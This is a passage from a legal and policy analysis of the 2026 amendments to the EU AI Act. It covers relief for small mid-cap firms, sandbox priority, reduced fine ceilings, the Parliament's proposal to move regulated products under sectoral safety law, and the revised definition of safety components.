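This condition excludes some very small firms while admitting much larger ones. A company with 20 employees that sells through a subsidiary has a linked enterprise, so it cannot use Article 63, while an independent company with 240 employees can. The condition makes more sense for a small firm owned by a large group that can lend it compliance staff, but adding the group's figures would usually put such a firm over the SME limits anyway. A test of the companies' combined size would have achieved the same aim without excluding the firm with 20 employees.

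A venture capital fund with a 30% stake normally does not count as a partner, so many start-ups with such investors can still use the simplified procedures. An industrial company with the same stake does count, so a start-up that accepts its investment can no longer use those procedures.

### Priority in regulatory sandboxes

In an AI regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. The company and the authority agree on a plan for what the company will test, for how long and with what safeguards. The tests can take place in real-world conditions. For example, the exam software firm might run its system in a few schools, with teachers checking every grade, and ask the authority whether its human oversight arrangements would be sufficient.

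The company gets advice on what the law requires while it can still change the design cheaply. The 2024 Act also protects it from administrative fines under the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, but it remains liable for any damage it causes. Every member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or with other states.

The final law gives SMEs and small mid-caps priority in a new EU-level sandbox, which the AI Office may set up under Article 57(3a). Priority could be valuable because places are likely to be limited. The March position was inconsistent. The recital in the committee report gave priority to both groups, but the article named only SMEs, as the Commission's proposal had done. Small mid-caps could hardly have relied on the recital alone. The final law corrects this by naming both groups in the article.

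The priority is narrower than it sounds, because the EU sandbox is only for systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly

- systems built on a general-purpose AI model, where the same company or group developed both the model and the system, and
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

Few small mid-caps develop their own general-purpose model, and fewer still run a very large platform. If the exam software firm builds its product on another company's language model, it has to apply to a national sandbox instead. Article 62 gives only SMEs priority access to national sandboxes. The 2024 Act also makes this access generally free for SMEs, and the amendments do not extend that to small mid-caps. The AI Office does not have to set up the EU sandbox, so priority access to it may never be used.

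Another amendment to Article 57 could indirectly help more firms. It adds small mid-caps to the group of companies that sandboxes should particularly help to reach the EU market faster. This sets an aim for the authorities that run sandboxes, including national ones, but does not give any firm a right to a place.

### Guidance and codes of conduct

Under three further articles, authorities are to consider small mid-caps (SMCs) when they help companies comply. Article 70(8) allows national authorities to give guidance and advice on the Act, in particular to SMEs and SMCs. Under Article 96, the Commission must pay particular attention to the needs of both groups when it writes guidelines on the high-risk requirements, the duties of deployers and other subjects. Article 95(4) contains a similar instruction for codes of conduct. These are voluntary commitments, for example by providers of AI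 outside the high-risk category to follow some of the high-risk requirements.

The March position included all three changes. They cost little and could be useful, since good guidelines may save a firm more than a shorter form would. But small mid-caps cannot insist on any of this help. National authorities "may" advise companies, and an authority with few staff might not. The new provision on support for AI literacy names SMEs but not small mid-caps.

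Companies that only use AI benefit much less from the package than companies that build it, because the documentation form and the rules on quality management apply to providers of high-risk systems. A logistics company with 500 employees that buys software to screen job applicants does not have to write this documentation, so it gains only from the guidance and the lower caps on fines.

### Lower ceilings for fines

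The change to fines in Article 99 is probably the most valuable to small mid-caps, because it requires no form or guideline from the Commission and covers deployers as well as providers. The article sets three ceilings, each with a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The higher of the two applies to large companies, and the lower to SMEs.

The Commission proposed treating SMCs like SMEs for all three ceilings on fines. The Parliament instead put SMCs in a separate paragraph, 6a, which refers to only two of the ceilings, and the final law does the same. The table shows the maximum fines for an SMC with €120 million in turnover and, for comparison, an SME with €40 million.

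| Breach | Fixed sum or share of turnover | SMC, 2024 Act | SMC, Commission's proposal | SMC, enacted law | SME, enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | €35 million | €8.4 million | €35 million | €2.8 million |
| Most other duties | €15 million or 3% | €15 million | €3.6 million | €3.6 million | €1.2 million |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €7.5 million | €1.2 million | €1.2 million | €0.4 million |

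For most breaches, including breaches of the high-risk requirements, the small mid-cap's maximum fine falls by 76%, from €15 million to €3.6 million. The turnover-based cap will almost always be the lower one for firms of this size, since 3% of turnover reaches €15 million only at a turnover of €500 million.

For prohibited practices, the maximum fine remains €35 million, which is 29% of this firm's annual turnover, compared with a maximum of 7% for a company with €1 billion in turnover. These practices carry the highest fines, and the maximum still jumps from €3.5 million to €35 million when an SME with €50 million in turnover becomes a small mid-cap.

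The stricter treatment is defensible because the bans cover practices such as social scoring, which a firm can avoid without a large compliance department. It is harder to defend for the ban on AI that creates intimate images of people without their consent, which the same law added and which has applied since 2 December 2026. A company can break that ban unintentionally if its image generator foreseeably produces such pictures and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Companies and authorities may honestly disagree about which safeguards are adequate, and a small mid-cap that misjudges this risks the full €35 million. A percentage ceiling would still have allowed a fine of €8.4 million in the example.

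The March text provided that "each fine referred to in this Article" should stay within the lower of the limits in paragraphs 4 and 5. Read literally, this could have capped fines for prohibited practices as well, at a lower level than the Commission had proposed. The final law removes this ambiguity by limiting the relief to fines under those two paragraphs.

The Parliament also wanted to deny the relief to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause harm on a large scale. A company with fewer than 750 employees can develop such a model and could otherwise qualify for the relief. The final law drops this exception, but that makes little difference because fines for breaching the rules on these models fall under Article 101, which sets a maximum of €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, for developers of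 every size. The exception would have affected only fines under Article 99, for example over a high-risk system that the same company sells.

These figures are ceilings, and most fines will probably be well below them. Article 99 also allows warnings and other non-monetary measures. Member states must now take into account the interests and economic viability of small mid-caps, as they already had to for SMEs. The same ceilings apply when the AI Office fines companies it supervises.

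The final law does not give smaller firms 30 days to correct a breach before an authority can fine them, although some summaries of the reform report that it does. The Parliament's amendments to Article 99 did not include such a period either. An authority may choose to begin with a warning, but a small mid-cap has no right to one.

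## How the Parliament would have moved regulated products out of the AI Act's direct rules

The largest change in the March position depended on the product rather than the company's size, unlike the support for small mid-caps, so multinationals would have gained from it as well as start-ups. When the committees voted on 18 March, the European Parliament announced that AI Act obligations "can be less stringent" for products with their own safety laws, and that the Commission should update those laws to close possible gaps.

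Amendment 81 reads "In Annex I, Section A is deleted", and Amendment 82 adds the deleted laws to Section B, so the high-risk rules would no longer have applied directly under any product law. The uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, would have stayed there.

In recital 23a, the European Parliament justified the transfer on the grounds that two sets of rules risked overlapping and raising costs without adding protection. It wanted product law to remain "the primary framework" and to fill any remaining gaps.

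### The twelve product laws

The Parliament's Amendment 75 would have added an article to the AI Act for each of the twelve product laws (Articles 110a to 110l). Each article would have amended one of those laws, in particular its essential requirements, which are the basic safety conditions a product must meet before sale.

| New article | Products | Law it would have amended | Where that law sets its essential requirements |
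|---|---|---|---|
| 110a | Machinery | Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Annex III |
| 110b | Toys | Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 | Annex II |
| 110c | Recreational craft | Directive 2013/53/EU | Annex I |
| 110d | Lifts | Directive 2014/33/EU | Annex I |
| 110e | Equipment for explosive atmospheres | Directive 2014/34/EU | Annex II |
| 110f | Radio equipment | Directive 2014/53/EU | Article 3 |
| 110g | Pressure equipment | Directive 2014/68/EU | Annex I |
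| 110h | Cableways | Regulation (EU) 2016/424 | Annex II |
| 110i | Personal protective equipment | Regulation (EU) 2016/425 | Annex II |
| 110j | Gas appliances | Regulation (EU) 2016/426 | Annex I |
| 110k | Medical devices | Regulation (EU) 2017/745 | Annex I |
| 110l | In vitro diagnostics | Regulation (EU) 2017/746 | Annex I |

The entries that Amendment 82 adds to Section B differ slightly from this table. There are thirteen because machinery appears twice, under a 2006 directive and the 2023 regulation that replaces it. For toys, the Parliament listed only the old 2009 directive, although Article 110b would have amended the new regulation, most of which applies only from August 2030. An AI toy sold in 2029 could therefore have left the AI Act's direct rules before the substitute rules applied to it. This looks like an oversight that negotiators could easily have corrected.

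### What would still have applied directly

Article 2(2) limits the AI Act to a few articles where high-risk AI belongs to a Section B product. The Parliament removed the reference to Section B, so that the limit covered the whole of Annex I. Only these articles would have applied:

- Article 6(1), which classifies the AI as high-risk;
- Article 60a, under which the Commission and member states can agree to allow tests in real-world conditions;
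- Articles 102 to 109 and 110a to 110l, which amend the product laws;
- Article 111, on systems already on the market, and Article 112, on reviews of the Act;
- Article 57, on regulatory sandboxes, but only as far as the product law has taken over the high-risk requirements.

None of these contains a rule on how to design, test or document an AI system. The "high-risk" label would have remained mainly to identify the systems that the amended product laws had to address. It would have applied to fewer systems, because the Parliament also narrowed the test for safety components.

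Read literally, the word "only" in Article 2(2) excludes the bans in Article 5, the AI literacy duty in Article 4 and the transparency rules for chatbots in Article 50, as well as the high-risk requirements. A toy with high-risk AI would then escape the ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities, while a simpler toy whose AI is not high-risk would remain subject to it. The Parliament can hardly have intended this, and a court might well avoid such a reading, since the list also omits the definitions in Article 3, and nobody can apply Article 6(1) without the definition of "AI system". The 2024 Act already used the same wording for transport, but extending it to toys and medical devices would have made the question much more pressing.

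The transfer would have left manufacturers with less freedom to test AI in real-world conditions than the Commission had offered them. The Commission wanted to let makers of Section A products test high-risk AI under Article 60, which allows a provider to start on its own initiative with a testing plan. The Parliament deleted that extension (Amendments 53 and 54). Unless its own product law permitted the test, a machine maker would have had to rely on Article 60a, which depends on an agreement between the Commission and member states.

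### The substitute rules in product law

The Parliament did not intend to leave the space empty. According to recital 23b, it wanted to "safeguard the horizontal nature" of the AI Act, meaning that similar AI should face similar requirements in every kind of product. The twelve new articles follow one pattern, with four rules in each:

- The Commission may change the product law's essential requirements by delegated act, a binding rule that the Commission writes and that the Parliament or the Council can block. It may do so to reflect technical progress or international developments, or to address emerging risks and technologies.
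- For high-risk AI, the "relevant requirements" in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act "shall be deemed to constitute" essential requirements of the product law.
- When the Commission writes delegated acts for products with high-risk AI, or common specifications (technical rules that can stand in for missing standards), it must take the same AI Act requirements and the relevant harmonised standards into account.
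- With regard to high-risk AI, the Commission may not go beyond the AI Act.

Chapter III, Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15) sets out the main technical requirements for high-risk AI systems, from risk management to cybersecurity. Manufacturers would have had to meet these requirements under medical device law or machinery law instead of the AI Act.

The "deemed" rule is stronger than the arrangement for cars and aircraft, whose makers have no new obligations until the Commission has written detailed rules. The ban on going beyond the AI Act has no counterpart in the transport articles. It sets a maximum for the Commission's rules but no minimum, because the Commission would have had to take the Act's requirements into account but not necessarily adopt them. The Commission could have concluded, for example, that device law already covers logging well enough, but it could not have required stricter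 tests for high-risk AI in toys than the AI Act does, even after a series of accidents.

The power to adopt delegated acts would also have reached well beyond AI. As worded, it would have let the Commission change the safety requirements for any lift, gas boiler or pressure vessel, with or without software. Under the EU treaties, a delegated act may change only the "non-essential elements" of a law, and it is doubtful whether the basic safety requirements for lifts fit that description. Some product laws already allow the Commission to adjust technical details, but this would have been a large new power to create through a bill about AI. Under Recital 23b, the Commission should openly consult authorities, notified bodies, civil society and industry before it acts, but the articles do not repeat that condition.

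### When the requirements would have taken effect

The Parliament empowered the Commission to adopt the delegated acts but did not oblige it to, and set no deadline for any of them. The effect of the change would therefore have depended largely on whether the "deemed" rule worked without them.

The wording suggests that the AI requirements would have become part of product law on 2 August 2028. The rule is a separate sentence with no condition attached, and it covers the high-risk systems "referred to in Article 6(1)". The March position made that article apply to products from the same date.

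Recital 23b gives some support to the opposite reading. It declares that the requirements should count as essential safety requirements, then adds that "for this purpose" the Commission should be able to adopt delegated acts, which suggests that the declaration would take effect only through those acts. The text also gives no criteria for deciding which of the AI Act's requirements are "relevant" to a pacemaker or a cable car, so without a delegated act, manufacturers and notified bodies would have had to decide case by case. The unconditional reading still seems better, but a company planning a product for 2028 could not have been sure of it.

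Even under the unconditional reading, changes to five of the twelve laws would generally have created duties for companies only through national law. These five laws, which cover recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment and pressure equipment, are directives, which bind member states. The new articles set no deadline for member states to change their laws. The resulting delay would have mattered most for radio equipment, which includes phones, smartwatches and most other wireless consumer devices.

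Harmonised standards raise a similar problem, because European standards bodies are writing the AI standards to support the AI Act. To give manufacturers the same presumption of compliance under machinery or device law, the Commission would probably have had to recognise the standards again under each law. Otherwise manufacturers would have faced the same requirements without the easiest way to prove they met them.

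Transport offers some experience with Section B. The committee report, European Parliament (2026), includes a letter from the Committee on Transport and Tourism, adopted on the day of the committee vote. The transport committee expected the effect of AI safeguards to depend largely on how they fit into existing rules and supervision. It also warned that differences between member states and modes of transport could lead to uneven application.

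It also welcomed a correction to aviation law. The 2024 Act had required the Commission to consider the AI requirements when using certain rule-making powers over aviation, and the Commission now wanted to add seven more articles of that law. The committee cited the medical assessment of air traffic controllers, ground handling and training as examples of areas where AI might spread. The Section B method thus covers only the powers that legislators remember to list. The "deemed" rule would have avoided that weakness, at least in the seven product laws that are regulations.

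### An AI diagnostic device under both versions

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumours on lung scans, and a public hospital buys it. Software that helps doctors diagnose disease is a medical device, and EU device law normally requires a notified body to check it before sale. The software is therefore high-risk under Article 6(1). The table compares the duties under the 2024 Act with those under the March position, assuming that the "deemed" rule works without delegated acts.

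| Subject | 2024 Act | March position |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, data, documentation, logging, oversight by design, accuracy | AI Act, Articles 8 to 15, alongside device law | The same requirements, as far as relevant, through device law |
| Assessment before sale | One assessment covering both laws | One assessment under device law |
| Quality management | AI Act, Article 17, which the company can build into its existing system | Device law only |
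| Monitoring after sale | AI Act, Article 72, and device law | Device law only |
| Agreements with suppliers of AI components | AI Act, Article 25(4) | No AI Act duty |
| The hospital's duties as deployer | AI Act, Article 26 | No AI Act duty |
| Penalties | AI Act fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches, plus penalties under device law | Penalties that each member state sets under device law |

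The change would have affected the company's engineers less than the deletion of a whole section suggests. They would still have needed training scans that represent the software's intended patients, a log of its operation, and a design that lets a radiologist understand and overrule it. The number of assessments would also have stayed the same, because Article 43(3) of the 2024 Act already combines the two checks. The company would have saved work mainly on the AI Act's rules for quality management, monitoring and suppliers. It would also have had one legal framework to follow and faced no fines under the AI Act.

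IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026), a summary for device makers from a Portuguese technology institute, describes device law as the main route to approval, with only the relevant AI Act provisions applying directly. The point about direct application follows recital 23a, where the Parliament wrote that AI in these products would remain subject to the Act "where relevant". Article 2(2) is narrower, and an article prevails over a recital, so the Act's technical requirements would have applied to device makers only through device law, if at all.

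The transfer would also have complicated the company's checks for bias. Article 10 requires it to check, for example, whether its software misses more tumours in one ethnic group than in another, and this duty would have returned as a "deemed" requirement. Read literally, however, the March position would not have restored the permission to use sensitive data for these checks, because Article 4a is not on the list of articles that would still apply to products. That permission was one of the flexibilities that the Parliament had advertised to companies. Device makers would have had to look for another legal basis in the GDPR, and might have found one.

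The March position would also have ended AI Act incident reports for medical devices. Under Article 73(10) of the 2024 Act, makers of these devices report deaths and injuries under device law, and use the AI Act only to report breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the software discriminated against a group of patients, that could be such a breach even before anyone had come to serious harm. Device law requires a report where an incident has led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health, so some cases of discrimination would still have reached an authority, but probably later.

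### Duties that product law could not easily restore

Delegated acts under the new articles could change only the essential requirements for products. Those requirements bind the manufacturer, so the Commission could not have used these acts to restore the duties that the AI Act places on the hospital.

Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system works. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, warn the provider and the authorities of risks, and tell its staff before introducing the system at their workplace. Losing these duties would weaken human oversight most, because the Act splits responsibility for it between the company, which must build software that a radiologist can overrule (Article 14), and the hospital, which must assign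 a competent radiologist to oversee it. Device law would have brought back only the company's duty.

National rules on hospitals and professional liability would have covered some of the gap, and hospitals have strong reasons to train radiologists. The same is less certain for a factory that buys a machine with AI safety functions, although employers also have duties under workplace safety law. The EU would have had to pass new legislation to restore the deployer's duties in full, and the March position did not require the Commission to propose any.

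Some AI Act duties never applied to these products, so the Parliament's position would not have removed them. The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, registration in the EU database under Article 49 and the individual's right to an explanation in Article 86 all concern systems that are high-risk under Annex III. For example, the 2024 Act does not require a hospital that uses the tumour software to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

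Products that also fall under Annex III are the exception. Emergency triage software, which helps to decide which patients a doctor sees first, can be both a medical device and an Annex III system. Under the 2024 Act, its provider must register it, and a public hospital must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The March position leaves open whether these duties would have survived. One could read Article 2(2) as limiting the Act for every system that Article 6(1) classifies as high-risk. But triage software could equally be high-risk under Annex III independently of device law, in which case all the duties would still apply. IPN noted that some medical devices may come under Annex III and would then have the earlier starting date of 2 December 2027, which fits the second reading.

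### Why the Parliament deleted the rules on notified bodies

The Commission had proposed several changes to relieve the shortage of notified bodies. An organisation that wanted to assess AI in medical devices, for example, could have submitted a single application and undergone a single examination for both the AI Act and device law, where device law provides for such a procedure. Notified bodies already working under a Section A law could have assessed the AI straight away if authorities had checked their independence and competence, but would have had to apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months. The Commission also wanted to clarify that a product that also falls under Annex III follows the procedure in product law.

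The Parliament deleted all of this (Amendments 7, 8, 39 to 42, 44 and 45) without giving a separate reason. The transfer almost certainly explains the deletions. These provisions all refer to Section A, and without it no notified body would have needed an AI Act designation to assess a product. Article 43(3) of the 2024 Act would have stayed in the text but applied to nothing.

This would have removed one cause of delay. It would also have removed the AI Act's own check on whether a body that has spent years testing pressure valves or X-ray machines can assess a machine learning system. How its competence was checked would have depended on the rules in each product law, some of which are much more detailed than others.

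In Amendment 63 the Parliament made certain assessments of AI systems "subject to Article 28(8)", but Amendment 39 deletes the proposal to create that paragraph. This broken reference and the mismatch over toys suggest that the transfer came late and that nobody had time to adapt the rest of the text to it.

### Who proposed the transfer and how the groups voted

The first draft by the two rapporteurs, Kokalari and McNamara, made only minor changes to the Commission's proposal, according to Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act*. Agence Europe's later report, *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*, explains that the draft contained only the points on which the two had been able to agree. The shadow rapporteurs, who follow a bill for the other political groups, then published their own amendments. Moving regulated products out of the Act's direct rules is more than a minor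 change, so it probably entered the text through those amendments or the negotiations that followed. The committee report presents the result as the joint work of both committees and names no individual author.

The only earlier request recorded in the report was much more modest. In an opinion adopted on 24 February by 18 votes to 6, the Committee on Legal Affairs, whose rapporteur was Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens, asked the lead committees to move only machinery to Section B, as the final law later did. It reasoned that the machinery regulation already contains many of the AI Act's safety requirements, particularly for self-learning machines. It also proposed a recital stating that the amendments would simplify the Act "without altering its scope", which would have been hard to reconcile with the transfer of all twelve laws.

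The rapporteurs' explanatory statement mentions the new dates and "targeted adjustments" on AI literacy, sensitive data, notified bodies, cybersecurity and sandboxes, but does not mention the transfer. The Parliament also did not ask its public health committee for an opinion, although medical devices were among the products most affected.

The rapporteurs declared that they had received input from industry associations such as Orgalim, which represents makers of machinery and other technology, and Applia, which represents makers of home appliances. They also heard from the TIC Council, the association of testing and certification companies, and from digital rights groups including EDRi and Access Now. The declaration does not include what any of them asked for.

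The members of each political group voted as follows in committee on 18 March, according to the roll call at the end of the European Parliament's report.

| Political group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 33 | 1 | 0 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| Renew (liberal) | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Patriots for Europe (right-wing) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
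| Greens/European Free Alliance | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right-wing) | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far-right) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The Left | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Members without a group | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Left was the only group in which a majority voted against. But the vote was on the whole report, which also contained the fixed dates, the ban on nudifier apps and the continued registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. A Green or Socialist member who disliked the transfer still had good reasons to vote for the package, and could expect negotiations with the Council to change it.

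## Which AI functions in a product count as safety components

A forklift truck can contain several AI systems, such as one that brakes for pedestrians, one that saves battery power and one that responds to spoken commands. The AI Act classifies each of them separately, whether it came with the truck, was added in a later software update or is provided as a remote service. Only systems that Article 6(1) classifies as high-risk have to meet the high-risk requirements, and this would also have been true under the Parliament's plan to apply those requirements through product law.

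Article 6(1) sets two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by Annex I, or itself be such a product, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment. Diagnostic software sold on its own is itself a medical device, so it meets the first condition however "safety component" is defined. For AI inside a larger product, whether Article 6(1) applies usually depends on that definition. The March position and the final law both changed the 2024 test, but the March version could have exempted far more AI.

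### The 2024 definition

Under Article 3(14) of the 2024 Act, a component counts as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The Act did not explain what a safety function was.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Evidence of this intention comes from the instructions, the technical documentation and the sales material. A camera system that stops a robot when someone enters its work area has a safety function. So does software that predicts when a safety-related part will wear out or supervises another safety system.

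Whether AI counts as a safety component under the failure route depends on how the product works, not on what the provider intended. The Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is a safety component if a malfunction could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result of a malfunction is a cold house or a higher bill.

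Failure includes wrong outputs, delays and a gradual loss of accuracy. The danger must be more than theoretical. Harm to health includes psychological trauma serious enough to affect everyday activities. The same definition of a safety component applies to every kind of product, even where a product law has its own.

### The March position

In March the European Parliament kept the definition of "safety component" in Article 3(14) unchanged and added a further test to Article 6(1). An AI safety component would have been high-risk only if its functioning was "necessary to ensure that the product or AI system complies" with EU safety requirements. The test would not have applied to AI systems that are themselves products.

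The amendment leaves unclear how to judge what is necessary. Suppose AI controls a lift's doors and detects obstacles. Under the Commission's draft, the AI is a safety component even if the maker only wanted the lift to run efficiently, because a malfunction could injure someone. If the lift has no other way of detecting a passenger in the doorway, the AI is clearly necessary.

But the lift might also have a conventional sensor that satisfies the law by itself, so the lift would still comply if the maker removed the AI. If the AI can override that sensor and close the doors on someone, though, the lift as sold is safe only while the AI works properly. Judging a product by whether it would comply without its AI would therefore have exempted some dangerous systems, while judging it as sold would have kept most of what the 2024 definition covers.

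The recital adds to the confusion because it applies the necessity test only to safety functions. Under that wording, components that qualify because their failure would be dangerous would not have to pass the test. The article applies the test to all safety components, and it prevails over the recital.

A separate amendment listed functions that do not count as safety functions, such as user assistance and convenience, provided their failure would not "directly create risks to health or safety". The amendment did not relax the necessity test, which a dangerous component could still fail.

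One reasonable argument for a necessity test is that high-risk duties could discourage a maker from adding an AI brake that no law requires, even though the brake may make a truck safer. Kokalari had similarly argued against punishing companies that add AI features to safe products. But people come to rely on optional safety features too, and a driver who expects the truck to brake may react later.

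### The enacted definition

The final law drops the necessity test. It keeps both routes in Article 3(14) and adds that a component has a safety function only if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. This closely matches the Commission's draft guidelines, so the addition changes little on the Commission's reading of the 2024 text. Recital 7 confirms that AI does not have a safety function just because it is part of a regulated product.

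The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI that companies use solely for non-safety aspects of certain functions:

- user assistance, such as spoken tips on how to operate a machine;
- performance optimisation, such as lower energy use;
- service efficiency, such as faster processing of customers' claims;
- automation or convenience, such as a heating schedule that follows a household's habits;
- quality control, such as spotting scratched paint.

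Article 6(1b) overrides these exclusions. If the failure or malfunctioning of an AI system would endanger health and safety, the system is a safety component whatever its purpose. This safeguard is stronger than the one in the March position because it covers indirect risks and is not subject to a necessity test.

The text is less clear about failures that would damage only property. Article 3(14) mentions property, but Article 6(1b) refers only to "health and safety". Software that saves energy but could burn out an expensive motor might therefore meet the definition, fall under an exclusion and not be covered by the safeguard. Recital 7 refers to property as well as people, which favours treating such software as a safety component, but a court could decide otherwise.

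### Which products need an outside assessment

The second condition excludes many products. If a product law lets makers assess a product themselves without any special condition, no AI inside that product is high-risk under Article 6(1).

Other product laws allow self-assessment only if the maker applies harmonised standards that cover the relevant requirements. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats these products as meeting the second condition even if the maker self-assesses. Otherwise a company could change the classification of its AI by choosing a different procedure. The recitals of the new toy regulation confirm this reading for toys. The final law also clarifies that a high-risk classification does not by itself oblige the maker to use a notified body.

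Article 6(1c) of the final law, which has no counterpart in the March position, narrows the second condition. A product does not meet the condition if it needs outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety. The law's examples are electromagnetic interference and the use of radio spectrum, unless they affect health and safety.

Article 6(1c) could matter more to makers of household electronics than the new definition of a safety component. The radio equipment directive always lets manufacturers assess electrical safety themselves, so any need for a notified body usually comes from other requirements. If a smart thermostat falls under that directive alone and uses AI to prevent dangerous overheating, the AI is a safety component but would probably not be high-risk under Article 6(1c).

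### Three cases

The table applies the three versions of the safety component test to three products. A "yes" means only that the AI passes this test. For the AI to be classed as high-risk, the product must also need outside assessment.

| AI function | 2024 definition | March position | Enacted definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking on a forklift | Yes | Uncertain if the truck meets the law without it | Yes |
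| Tuning a machine's energy use | Only if failure is dangerous | Probably not; uncertain if failure is dangerous | Only if failure is dangerous; uncertain for damage to property alone |
| Voice assistant in a connected toy | Probably not; uncertain for harmful answers | Probably not | Probably not; uncertain for harmful answers |

The forklift example comes from *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), an article by two leaders of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). In the example, AI is supposed to detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake, but it fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes. The driver stops the truck just in time.

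The truck's automatic braking system is meant to prevent injury, so it has a safety function under the 2024 and enacted definitions. Under the March position, its maker could have argued that the truck already met the law with an ordinary brake and a trained driver. An authority could have replied that a truck sold with automatic braking is safe only if that braking works. Neither argument is obviously wrong, which is a serious defect in a test meant to give companies certainty.

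The braking system probably meets the second condition too. According to *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’*, a page on the ETUC's position from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, the new machinery regulation requires independent assessment of machinery that uses AI in safety-related functions. The final law has moved machinery to Section B, but the classification still matters because the Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law for the systems that Article 6(1) covers.

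Whether the energy software is a safety component depends on what it controls. If it only dims a display or slows an idle conveyor belt, its failure wastes electricity, and it is not a safety component under any version of the definition. But if it can cut power to a pump that holds up a heavy load, a malfunction could crush someone. The enacted definition covers the software in that case, as the 2024 definition did. Under the March position, the maker could have pointed out that the machine would comply without the software.

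Even the dangerous version might not be high-risk, because the machine must also need an outside assessment. Saving energy is not a safety-related function, so this software may not trigger that assessment by itself. In that case, the software would be high-risk only if the machine needed an assessment for another reason.

The voice assistant is the hardest case. Under the Commission's draft, AI that recommends music in a connected toy is not a safety component, and an assistant that tells stories or answers simple questions looks similar. But an assistant that can talk about anything might encourage a child to try something dangerous, or cause serious distress. The draft counts incorrect outputs as failures and psychological trauma as harm, so an authority could classify such an assistant as a safety component under the 2024 or enacted definition, but the authority would have to show a real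 danger in that particular toy.

Under the March position, the toy would probably have complied without its assistant, which suggests that the assistant was not necessary. The result could differ if toy law's safety requirements covered the assistant's answers. If a company sells a robot companion whose whole purpose is conversation, an authority might regard the robot as an AI system that is itself a product, and then none of the three definitions would matter.

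Toy law would also have to require outside assessment, or allow self-assessment only if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards. Under the final law, outside assessment required only because of the toy's radio connection no longer meets this condition.

### Did the old definition reach too far?

In recital 7 of the European Union's 2026 regulation, the legislators presented the manufacturers' argument that the old definition left providers unsure whether their AI was a safety component and risked making systems high-risk without sufficient reason.

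The complaint that the 2024 definition was unclear is stronger than the complaint that it covered too much. The Commission reads that definition as already excluding most AI in washing machines, refrigerators and televisions. But this reading appeared only in May 2026, in a draft that does not bind courts. Until then, a cautious company might have treated a harmless feature as high-risk, or left it out, to avoid a fine. The new wording gives such a company more certainty, though the company still has to work out what happens when its AI fails.

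Trade unions feared that a narrower definition would exempt AI that protects workers. industriAll Europe, which represents workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, wrote to Kokalari that further narrowing risked "de facto deregulation" of systems that directly affect workers' health and safety. The ETUC gave a similar warning in *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections*, a statement published by EAKL, Estonia's trade union confederation. The ETUC pointed out that the 2024 Act covered only safety components in products that need third-party assessment, so a narrower definition would shrink an already limited group.

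The enacted text resolves much of this concern. Without the necessity test, the forklift's braking system clearly qualifies, and a maker cannot avoid the classification by advertising the system as "driver assistance". The Commission's draft likewise treats lane assistance in cars as a safety component if unexpected steering could cause a crash, even if the maker calls it a comfort feature. In August, after the law had taken effect, Ståhl and Romani still warned that any further narrowing could exclude AI-supported braking. That is a fair objection to the March wording or to a future amendment, but not to the definition now in force.

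After the deal, industriAll Europe still described the definition as weakened. The exclusions do give makers new arguments in borderline cases. For example, if a forklift's AI warns the driver about pedestrians but cannot brake, the maker could call it user assistance and argue that a missed warning leaves the driver no worse off than in a forklift without the AI. A warning meant to prevent collisions is better understood as having a safety function, but the maker makes the first judgement.

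When a manufacturer decides that the AI in its product is not a safety component, others may not learn of that decision until an inspection or an accident. The duty to document and register such decisions covers only the uses in Annex III.

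## Whether the AI Act duplicates product safety law

The Parliament's case for moving regulated products out of the Act's direct rules depends on the factual claim that these products already face much the same requirements under their own safety laws. Kokalari relied on this claim when she called for an end to overlaps with product law. The stronger version of the claim, which would justify dropping requirements, is that product law already contains the AI Act's requirements, so the Act adds cost but no protection. A weaker version is that the Act does add something, but companies have to prove the same things twice, in separate files or to separate auditors, which would justify only merging the procedures.

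### The requirements side by side

The table compares the Act's main requirements with those of two product laws, the 2017 Medical Devices Regulation and the 2023 Machinery Regulation. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and already contains rules for machines that learn. "Partly" means that the product law covers only some of the requirement, or only some of the risks.

| AI Act | Medical Devices Regulation | Machinery Regulation |
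|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Partly: same process, but no fundamental rights | Partly: assessment before sale, for physical harm |
| Data quality (Article 10) | Partly: clinical evidence, but no rules on training data | Absent |
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | Absent | Partly: safety decisions and software versions |
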